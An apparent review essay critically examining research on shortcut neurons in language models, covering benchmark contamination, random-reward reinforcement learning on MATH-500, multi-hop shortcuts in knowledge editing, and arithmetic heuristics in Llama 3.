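Across the copies they fine-tuned themselves, the researchers report a rank correlation of 0.97 between GSM8K scores after patching and scores on the reference test, OpenMathInstruct-2. That figure combines Llama 2 and Mistral. Every Mistral copy scored higher than every Llama 2 copy on both tests, so the correlation would be fairly high even if the order within each family were random. Among the nine copies of each model, patching raises the correlation from 0.75 to 0.93 for Mistral but lowers it from 0.88 to 0.80 for Llama 2. The Llama 2 copies have similar reference scores, so a little noise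 can change their order.

(The reference scores in the tests with MAWPS and MATH are unusable for this purpose. They are identical in every row, although the contaminated models trained on different data, so one set is probably a copying error.)

A drop in score after patching is a reason to suspect contamination but doesn't prove it. The contaminated Mistral copy trained once on paraphrased test questions fell by 7.1 points, but the clean Llama 2 copy trained only on the legitimate training set also fell by 6.5. Large drops are stronger evidence, since no clean copy lost more than 6.5 points.

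The method needs the weights of both the model and its base model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Locating the neurons took 78 hours on three data-centre GPUs for each base model. Above all, the base model must be clean. If it saw the test questions in pretraining, patching could reintroduce memorised solutions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they could only assume their base models were clean.

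### When random rewards raise accuracy

Contamination of the base model may explain a strange result in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that this training improves some models even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

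Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a model's ability to produce right answers must have come from somewhere else. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had memorised MATH-500 problems in pretraining and that any reinforcement learning makes it more likely to recall them. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible. They compared the base model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards, which are random, incorrect or based only on format.

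They first tested whether models had memorised the test, by giving them only the beginning of a question and checking whether they could complete it and give its answer. Qwen2.5-Math could often do this for MATH-500 before spurious training, and the training made it better at completing and answering questions that it had first got wrong and later got right. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, could hardly do the task at all. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that earlier work had found to be free of leaks, Qwen's completions did not clearly improve. Completing a question from its opening words is hard to explain without memorisation, so this is good evidence that at least some of MATH-500 had leaked.

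The second piece of evidence is perplexity. For an answer $Y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ after a prompt $X$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $y_t$. For an answer of one token, this is 1 divided by the token's probability, so raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the perplexity from 4 to 2. Yan and colleagues measured perplexity before training with wrong rewards and after 50, 100 and 150 steps. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell steadily, while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high.

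They call this a "Perplexity Paradox" and take it as a sign that the model maps prompts directly to memorised answers. The pattern fits that explanation, but a fall in answer perplexity alone would fit almost any training that makes correct answers more likely. LiveMathBench is a useful control, but it is also a much harder test, on which the trained model gets only 21% right. The correct answers might remain improbable because the model can't work them out, not only because it hasn't seen them.

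### Layers 18 to 20, and the layers after them

To find where the change happened, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying MLP activations recovered more accuracy than copying attention activations. Recovery was already high in early layers, stayed high through layers 18 to 20, and dropped sharply at layer 21. They also replaced parts of each MLP with uninformative weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Replacing the gate and up matrices changed predictions most at layers 21 and 22.

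They conclude that layers 18 to 20, which they call the "Functional Anchor", trigger the recall of a memorised answer, and that the layers from 21 onwards, the "Structural Adapters", adapt to this signal and pass it on. Patching alone would not single out layers 18 to 20, since patching earlier layers recovered about as much accuracy, but two other analyses support the choice. The internal states for "leaked" and other questions diverged fastest in layers 18 to 20, and a probe distinguished the two types of question best at layer 20.

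The researchers then put the base model's MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model. They did this separately for "leakage" questions, which the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, and for "stable" questions, which it had got right both times. The table shows accuracy on the leakage questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
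| Layers 18–20 reset to base weights | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset to base weights | 92% | 78% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that the trained model had gained over the base model on MATH-500, so these layers contribute to the improvement. The samples may be as small as 50 questions, since every percentage is an even number. If so, 12 points are only 6 questions.

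Resetting hardly affected the stable questions. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that genuine reasoning doesn't depend on these layers, but the base model had also answered those questions correctly, so restoring some of its weights was unlikely to make the trained model fail. The reset shows which layers contain the effects of training, and the pattern would be the same if training had improved the model's reasoning.

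These layers also can't produce the improvement alone. A model with trained MLP weights only in layers 18 to 22 scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the base model's 50%. The effect of training may be spread across more layers, or the trained layers may work badly when the layers around them come from the base model.

The mechanism's location varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, which also shows signs of contamination, patching did not produce the same pattern, and the peak in the gate and up matrices came at layer 33. Anyone who wants to suppress the mechanism would have to locate it again in each model.

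### Scaling individual neurons

The most direct test of shortcut neurons in this study changes only ten neurons in a layer. To choose them, Yan and colleagues look at the ten tokens that each neuron's output vector promotes most and count how many of the correct answer's tokens are among them. If $n_j$ is that number, and the answer has $|Y|$ tokens in total, the score of neuron $j$ is

$$s_j = |a_j|\Big(1 + \lambda\,\frac{n_j}{|Y|}\Big)$$

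where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts. A neuron scores highly if it is very active, and even more so if it promotes the correct answer. With $\lambda = 1$, for instance, a neuron with an activation of 3 that promotes the whole answer would score 6, and one with the same activation that promotes unrelated words would score 3.

The researchers then scaled the activations of the top ten neurons up or down throughout the solution. Layer 18 was the most sensitive, with suppression lowering accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8% and amplification raising it by 4.4%. In layer 25, every change lowered accuracy. On LiveMathBench, scaling had no consistent effect.

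Suppressing ten neurons has a notable effect of about 4%, but this is small compared with the 21.4 points that random rewards added to MATH-500, so most of the improvement remains. In a scan of all 28 layers, silencing the selected neurons clearly reduced accuracy in layers 22 and 23, which are outside the group that supposedly triggers recall. The accuracies in that scan move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 questions. With so few questions, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 8 points, so differences between single layers mean little.

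The choice of neurons also makes the result ambiguous. The score is calculated using the correct answer, so neurons that promote that answer score higher, whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Suppressing them should make the answer less likely in both cases. The lack of a consistent effect on LiveMathBench counts against this objection, but the model solves few of those problems even without suppression. A random-neuron control in the same layer, and a comparison with new problems as difficult as those in MATH-500, would have made the result much clearer.

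One example does look like recall, because the model gave the right answer after working that contradicts it. The problem asks for the infinite sum of $F_{n+1}/(F_n F_{n+2})$, where $F_n$ are the Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. With the selected neurons' activations tripled, the model wrote a short program and then a list of results, which must be made up because the program as written would stop with an error. The partial sums in the list pass 2 and keep growing to 2.519, yet the model gave 2 as their limit.

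With the activations reduced to a fifth, the model produced a false sum of 2.9999... and answered 3. Yan and colleagues report that the model also failed without scaling, which would mean that amplification enabled it to answer correctly. However, in their transcript of the unscaled run, the model also seems to arrive at 2, although the four terms it adds come to only 1.675. It may therefore have recalled a memorised answer even without amplification.

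### An audit instead of a correction

Yan and colleagues propose an audit that suppresses these neurons only when a probe on layer 19 suggests that the model is recalling an answer. If the probe's score is higher than on 99% of control prompts, the audit halves the activations of 50 neurons in that layer. If a correct answer then becomes wrong, the researchers conclude that it depended on the shortcut.

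The researchers tested this method on 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had gone from answering incorrectly to answering correctly during training. The probe flagged 79 of them, and suppression made 19 answers wrong, so accuracy fell from 100% to 85.2%. On four other benchmarks with 330 questions in total, the probe flagged only three, and accuracy changed by one point on one benchmark and not at all on the others.

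The probe therefore distinguishes the MATH-500 questions well from those on the other tests. But the stable accuracy on the other tests is almost no evidence about whether suppression harms reasoning, because the audit suppressed neurons on only 3 of the 330 questions. To find out, the researchers would have to suppress the same neurons on the other 327 too.

The fall from 100% is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose the 128 questions because the trained model had got them right, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Repeating the test without suppression probably wouldn't produce the whole drop, since the trained model scored 98% on leakage questions in the earlier experiment. Suppressing 50 random neurons might produce more of it. Of the 79 flagged answers, 60 stayed correct, so either the suppression was too weak to block recall or many of these answers didn't depend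 on recall.

### Is every question that turned right a leaked one?

The study labels a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The whole study depends on this label, and there are three reasons to doubt it.

First, an answer can change by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 questions and learns nothing in training, on average $500 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 80$ questions will still go from wrong to right, and another 80 from right to wrong. Something like this seems to have happened here. The base model should fail on the leakage questions by definition, yet it got 78% of those from MATH-500 right when Yan and colleagues tested it again. They attribute this to contamination that was already accessible before training. That is possible, but the model could equally have been able to solve most of these problems and made a mistake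 the first time.

The labelling problem is even clearer with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers repeated the experiment on 38 leakage questions, which the trained model should have got right by definition, but it got only 15 (39.5%) right. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered this to one (2.6%). The effect is large, but a label that disagrees with the model's answers more than half the time is a poor basis for identifying memorised questions.

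Second, the label "leaked" also fits questions that were not leaked. The model's answers to some LiveMathBench questions went from wrong to right too, although Yan and colleagues consider that benchmark clean. This happened on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers suggest that training helped the model to format its solutions and use abilities it already had. If so, the same presumably happened on MATH-500, and some of the questions they call leaked there must have improved for this harmless reason.

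Third, a model may have seen a question once in training without memorising the answer, and still have to solve it. Conversely, a stable question that the model always gets right may be the one it has memorised best, but it is still labelled as an example of genuine reasoning.

### The case for existing skills

Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation: reinforcement learning brings out skills that the model acquired in pretraining. They suggest that this happens through clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Even with random rewards, training could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This would help a model whose usual approach is good, but it would also make a model that usually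 recalls memorised answers do so more often.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Random rewards without clipping raised the MATH-500 accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not improve in the same way.

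This weakens the idea that contamination alone determines which models improve, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. Chen and colleagues mention that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model may have memorised less, since Yan and colleagues found weaker signs of leakage in it.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to strong models. Suppose a model writes $G$ solutions to a problem and $n_c$ of them are correct. Compared with correct rewards, random ones cost the correct solutions an average of

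$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}$$

in training signal. With 16 solutions, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 3 if 12 are correct. But it is also 3 if only 4 are correct, so strength reduces the loss only for models that are right more than half the time. The formula also explains only why training does less harm. On average, random rewards give correct solutions no advantage over wrong ones, so a smaller loss is not yet a reason for accuracy to rise.

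The best evidence for existing skills comes from problems that could not have leaked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generated new arithmetic word problems and trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on them with random rewards. Late in pretraining, this raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average. Shortly after the developers switched from mostly web text to selected, task-focused data, it raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a baseline of 13.5%, and four of eight runs reached 59% or more.

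In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a certain format. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy never went above 23%. A model can't recall the answer to a question it never receives, so this training must have improved something more general. The researchers point out that this might just be a reliable way of writing out solutions.

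These gains are unreliable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later training stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them. OLMo-2 is one of the control models that spurious training did not improve on Yan and colleagues' benchmarks, which they attribute to the absence of memorised answers. But the new results show that OLMo-2 can improve without memorised answers, at least at some checkpoints and on easier problems.

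Both explanations can be true of the same model. The completed questions and the Fibonacci example make it likely that Qwen2.5-Math recalled some MATH-500 answers, while the arithmetic experiments show that random rewards can also bring out skills. Nobody has measured how much of Qwen's improvement comes from each. Neurons chosen from a mixture of recalled and newly solved questions may support both recall and problem solving, in which case suppressing them to correct a score would make the corrected score too low.

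A better label would identify memorised questions independently of whether training changed the answer. Researchers could count a question as memorised if the base model can complete its text from the opening words, and as improved only if training raises the model's success rate, measured over many attempts. They could then use some of the memorised questions to choose neurons, and suppress those neurons while the model answers the remaining memorised questions and the improved questions that show no sign of memorisation. If the neurons serve only recall, accuracy should fall on the memorised questions and hold steady on the others.

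## Erasing neurons that skip steps in multi-hop questions

A model can also memorise a link between two things that training texts often mention together, and use it to skip a step. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and someone asks which continent will host them. This is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, that the host is Japan and that Japan is in Asia. Japan is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the training texts often mentioned these Games and Asia together, the model can answer "Asia" without using Japan.

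Both routes give the same answer until someone changes the middle fact. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it answers one factual question differently, for instance by naming France as the host of the Games. A model that works out the continent from the host country should then answer "Europe". But the edit leaves the link between the Games and Asia intact, so a model that relies on this link still answers "Asia".

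A model may use both routes at once. Suppose the direct link adds 3 to the logit of "Asia", and the two-step route adds 2 to the logit of the host country's continent. Before the edit, "Asia" has 5 and "Europe" has 0. After the edit, "Asia" still leads by 3 to 2. Erasing the direct link then puts "Europe" ahead by 2 to 0. But if the model has no working two-step route, erasing the link leaves both at 0, which removes the old answer without producing the right one.

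### Counting how often two entities appear together

Ju, Chen and colleagues appear to have been the first to address this shortcut by erasing neurons, in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024). They used 3,000 items from MQuAKE, a benchmark for knowledge editing, with equal numbers of two-, three- and four-hop questions. To find likely shortcuts, they counted how often the first entity and the final answer appear in the same paragraph of Wikipedia.

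More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America", the starting entity and answer of a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, appeared together 35,435 times. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump", the starting entity and answer of a question about the head of state of Rivers's country, never appeared together. Counts from a sample of Dolma, an open collection of training text, had a correlation of 0.74 with those from Wikipedia.

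These counts don't show that a model has learned a link, because they are also high for any two common names. A model might answer "United States" to the Twitter question because that is a common answer to questions about citizenship, whatever the company.

### Comparing the neurons behind one fact and several

To see which neurons a model relies on, Ju and colleagues score each neuron with a form of integrated gradients:

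$$\text{Attr}_j = \frac{a_j}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\,a_j\big)}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $m$ is the number of steps, which is 20. If $a_j$ is 4 and the gradient is 0.1 for the first ten steps and 0 for the rest, the score is $\frac{4}{20} \times 1 = 0.2$. Neurons that score above 0.2 count as crucial.

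The researchers then compare the crucial neurons for a multi-hop question with those for the single facts behind it:

$$O = \frac{|N_{\text{single}} \cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}$$

They reason that a model working step by step should reuse the neurons for the single facts, so a low overlap suggests a shortcut. (They define $N_{\text{single}}$ as the neurons that all the single-hop questions share. But they also explain its large size by the fact that it covers two to four questions, which makes sense only if it contains the neurons for any of them.)

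In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the overlap was 2.89% for pairs that appeared together more than ten times and 3.41% for other pairs. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the overlap rose to 3.46% and 3.61%. Ju and colleagues conclude that frequent pairs have stronger shortcuts and that written reasoning reduces the use of shortcuts. However, the differences are tiny, and one of them reverses when the threshold for counting a neuron as crucial is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

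The overlap is low partly because the single-hop set is about ten times as large as the multi-hop set, so the overlap couldn't exceed about 10% even if the model reused every multi-hop neuron. An overlap of 2.89% means that roughly 29% of the multi-hop neurons are also crucial for single facts. Erasing the multi-hop neurons could therefore damage the facts that the model needs for the two-step route.

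### What happened after erasure

Ju and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three methods. MEND uses a small trained network to calculate the weight changes, ROME writes the new fact into one MLP layer, and MEMIT spreads it over several. They then asked each multi-hop question in three phrasings. They counted a "shortcut failure" when the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. Depending on the model and method, between 14.6% and 24.1% of the 3,000 items had at least one shortcut failure.

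The erasure experiment used only items whose first and last entities appeared together more than ten times. The neurons that were crucial for all three phrasings were set to zero. The table shows the results before and after erasure.

| Model and editing method | Shortcut failure on at least one phrasing | Correct on at least one phrasing | Correct on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.83% → 25.35% | 29.15% → 29.62% | 19.56% → 18.42% |
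| GPT-J, ROME | 18.80% → 17.52% | 13.67% → 15.77% | 8.64% → 8.36% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.92% → 22.13% | 12.53% → 14.05% | 7.98% → 8.07% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEND | 31.06% → 21.47% | 24.97% → 23.75% | 9.97% → 9.31% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 32.10% → 25.36% | 17.66% → 19.18% | 7.03% → 6.93% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 29.34% → 22.12% | 17.46% → 20.13% | 7.12% → 6.74% |

Shortcut failures fell in all six cases, by an average of 7.9 percentage points in Llama 2 and 1.9 in GPT-J. The percentages are consistent with a set of 1,053 items. If that is the size, the smallest drop, for GPT-J with MEND, is only five items.

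Erasure mainly reduced how often the models gave the old answer, without making them use the edited fact. This gives little support to Ju and colleagues' claim that erasure makes the models reason along the correct path. Counting each phrasing separately and averaging over the six cases, shortcut failures fell from 22.0% to 17.0% of answers, but correct answers rose only from 14.6% to 14.7%. The share of items with at least one correct answer rose in five cases, while the share with three correct answers fell in five.

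Some of the drop may come from items where the model still gives its old answer. An item counts as a shortcut failure only if the model gets all the single-hop questions right, so it also leaves this category if erasure makes the model forget one of those facts. The researchers don't report how many items moved to the other kinds of failure, or a control that erases random neurons.

The method for choosing neurons adds to the doubt. A neuron counts as crucial if it raises the probability of the answer, whether through the direct link or through the bridge entity. The procedure separates the two only by restricting itself to pairs that often appear together. Those pairs also tend to involve famous entities, about which a model has stored more facts. This might be why, before erasure, the models did better on these items than on the full set in all six cases, even though a strong shortcut should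 have made the items harder to edit.

A model can also give the old answer after an edit without using a direct link. Suppose an edit changes the citizenship a model gives for Jack Dorsey, Twitter's CEO in the benchmark, from the United States to Latvia. ROME makes this change in layer 5 of GPT-J. If the model hasn't yet identified Dorsey as the CEO in the question by that layer, it has to retrieve his citizenship in a later layer, where it may still retrieve "United States". The model would then give the old answer even though it took both steps.

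### Do these neurons store facts?

The scoring method comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues, who coined the term "knowledge neurons" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They found that setting a few MLP neurons to zero makes a model less likely to correctly recall a fact such as the capital of Canada, and argued that those neurons store the fact.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object that the neurons store "token expression patterns", meaning which words tend to appear together, rather than knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", so grammar can be traced to neurons about as well as facts can.

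Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to track how often words appear together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

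Niu and colleagues found a similar problem with ROME. After they used it to edit GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This prompt has no chain of facts to skip, so it also shows that a model can give an old answer after an edit without taking a multi-hop shortcut.

Ju and colleagues reply that they want to know how a model reaches its decisions, not where it stores knowledge, and that patterns of expression can reveal this too. This is a reasonable defence of the overlap measure, which only compares the neurons that matter for different questions, but a weaker defence of erasure. If the erased neurons simply make "Asia" a likely word after a question about continents, zeroing them would weaken the old answer whether or not the model skipped steps, but wouldn't help the model find the new one. The results in the table fit this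 explanation.

### Questions without a direct link

Erasing a shortcut helps only if the model can combine the facts without it. Testing this requires questions with no shortcut to begin with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. "Latent" means that the model answers without writing out the steps. Citing this work, Balesni, Korbak and Evans conclude in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, later revised) that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of the success on ordinary two-hop questions.

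Balesni and colleagues went further by using invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always placing the two in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the other 243 pairs, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered the two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance.

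The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, but that makes the shortcut possible again. The researchers point out that a model trained on "Russ" and "Showing" together can learn to connect them directly.

Models can also combine facts in a less artificial case, where only the first fact is new. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created those languages. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. This is roughly a third of the $0.99 \times 0.65 = 64\%$ it would have scored if it always combined the facts it knew. Because the people were invented, the model could not have relied on a direct link between them and the answers.

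For comparison, *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions without removing those with possible shortcuts. On two-hop questions where the model could recall all the single facts, it got 609 right and 420 wrong, or 59% right. The questions and prompts differ, so the gap between 59% and a third only roughly indicates how much direct links help.

Liu and colleagues also show that it can be hard to tell the two routes apart inside a model. They extracted the entities that the model's internal states represent at each layer. In four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at about layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity, which appeared at about layer 5.6. They didn't find this reversal in two-hop questions. An early answer could come from a direct link, or the model may recall several related facts at once and select among them later.

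Balesni and colleagues mention an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), which found real two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits. Erasing the shortcut should help when a model has both, but smaller models may hardly have a two-hop route. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with all the facts in the prompt: three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. None of the models tested, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. However, Llama 3 8B Instruct had some success with facts in the prompt in tests by Balesni and colleagues, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can make two hops.

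In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such failures. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on invented facts and some two-hop questions. It learned all the individual facts, but it could answer a new two-hop question only if the second fact had served as the second step of a question in training. On other new two-hop questions, its accuracy stayed near chance.

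The cause seems to be where the model looks up each fact. When someone asks where Hay was born, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. When someone asks where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up her birthplace, which they may never have learned to do. This also weakens Ju and colleagues' overlap measure, because a model could take both steps and still use different neurons for the second fact than when asked about that fact alone.

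Zhang and colleagues propose adding an ability instead of erasing a shortcut. They made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model could look up the second fact with the same weights it used for the first. With this change, the model succeeded on all four types of two-hop question, including those it had failed.

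## Arithmetic, where the heuristics do the calculating

People who erase a shortcut hope the model has a sound method to fall back on. In arithmetic it may not, because the model seems to calculate using a large collection of simple partial rules. Each of these heuristics alone would usually give a wrong answer, but together they are mostly right, so they are parts of the calculation rather than shortcuts.

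Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm, as children do in column addition, or have memorised the answers. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that the models do neither and instead use a "bag of heuristics". Their paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

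### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

The prompts were bare sums such as "226 − 68 =", with every number short enough to be a single token. For each of the four basic operations, the researchers took 100 prompts that the model answered correctly. They then patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the original answer (158) and $r'$ the other prompt's answer (38), the effect of the replacement is

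$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $P$ is the probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.02, both ratios are 2 and the effect is 1. The measure uses ratios, so a component can also score highly by making a very improbable answer slightly less improbable.

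In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads mattered for arithmetic. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. One head copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator, and a third copies the second number. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer at that position.

To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with their averages. They measured the logit of the correct answer as a share of the highest logit, then rescaled it so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96, which they describe as 96% of the model's performance. This score doesn't measure accuracy. If the correct answer is 158 and its logit is 19, but 157 has a logit of 20, the correct answer has 95% of the highest logit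 and the model still gets the sum wrong.

They then measured the effect of every neuron in the later layers and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the neurons there. The score stayed high when the other neurons in those layers were set to their average values, although the earlier MLPs still worked as usual.

The important neurons differ somewhat between operations. Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, but this doesn't fit their own overlap figure. For an average pair of operations, the shared neurons make up 54% of the two sets combined. Each set has 3,200 neurons, so about 2,240 must be shared, and on average no more than 30% could be unique.

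### Adding up rules to reach 158

One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular remainder (such as results that leave 3 when divided by 5), a digit pattern (such as a 5 in the tens place) or two equal operands. Some respond to only one of the operands, for example when it is even. These neurons often don't promote particular answers and seem to supply information to later layers.

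The table shows how such rules could pick out the answer to 226 − 68. The weights are invented, and a real model uses many more rules.

| Rule | Weight | 158 | 168 | 173 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is even | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The result leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The result leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
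| Total | | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The model can apply each of these rules without computing the full answer. An even number minus an even number is even, and the remainders of 226 and 68 determine the remainder of the result. Only 158 satisfies all four rules, and if any one is missing, it ties with another number. But with a fifth rule that favours a 5 in the tens place, the model could lose the rule about division by 3 and still answer correctly.

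Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons automatically. For a rule that applies to $k$ of the possible prompts, they took the $k$ prompts on which a neuron was most active or, for rules about the result, did most to promote the correct answer. They counted the neuron as implementing the rule if at least 60% of these prompts satisfied it. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

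That threshold is strict for narrow rules but easy to meet for broad ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose activity is unrelated to parity would already reach about 50%. The rule list is also long, with 83 possible remainders for the result alone. The 91% may therefore include some loose matches, so the case for the heuristics depends more on the effect of switching them off.

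### Switching off one heuristic at a time

For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues drew 100 prompts that satisfy its rule and 100 that don't, all of which the model had answered correctly. They set the activation of every neuron in that heuristic to zero and measured accuracy on both sets. The second set is a good control because the same neurons are suppressed for both.

On the prompts that satisfied the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from a starting value of 95%. (The starting value would be 100% if the model had answered all these prompts correctly, so the 95% may be its accuracy on arithmetic in general.) For most heuristics the drop was smaller on the other prompts, but the researchers plot those results without stating an average. They say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to prompts that satisfy their rule, and because several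 heuristics support each answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers therefore suppressed several heuristics at once. For each prompt, they listed the rules that its operands and correct result satisfy, then zeroed the neurons that best match those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't apply to the prompt. The comparison neurons are also influential in arithmetic, so this is a strong control.

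The neurons seem to play this role from early in training. Nikankin and colleagues tested published copies of Pythia from different stages of training, every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At the intermediate stages, neurons that would still be in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced.

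Pythia is a weak model for this purpose, however, because even at the end of training it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on these prompts. The experiments cover the sums it can do, and a model that learns arithmetic well might develop differently.

When Llama 3 8B makes a mistake, the applicable rules seem to be present but have too little weight. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

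### What remains after suppression

*Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an even stronger effect for addition in Llama 3 8B. Zeroing the 320 most influential neurons, about 0.07% of the model's total, lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%. Accuracy was 92.1% when 320 random neurons were zeroed instead.

Suppressing the heuristic neurons removes the model's ability to do arithmetic. Pruning neurons because they follow simple rules may therefore remove the only method the model has for a task.

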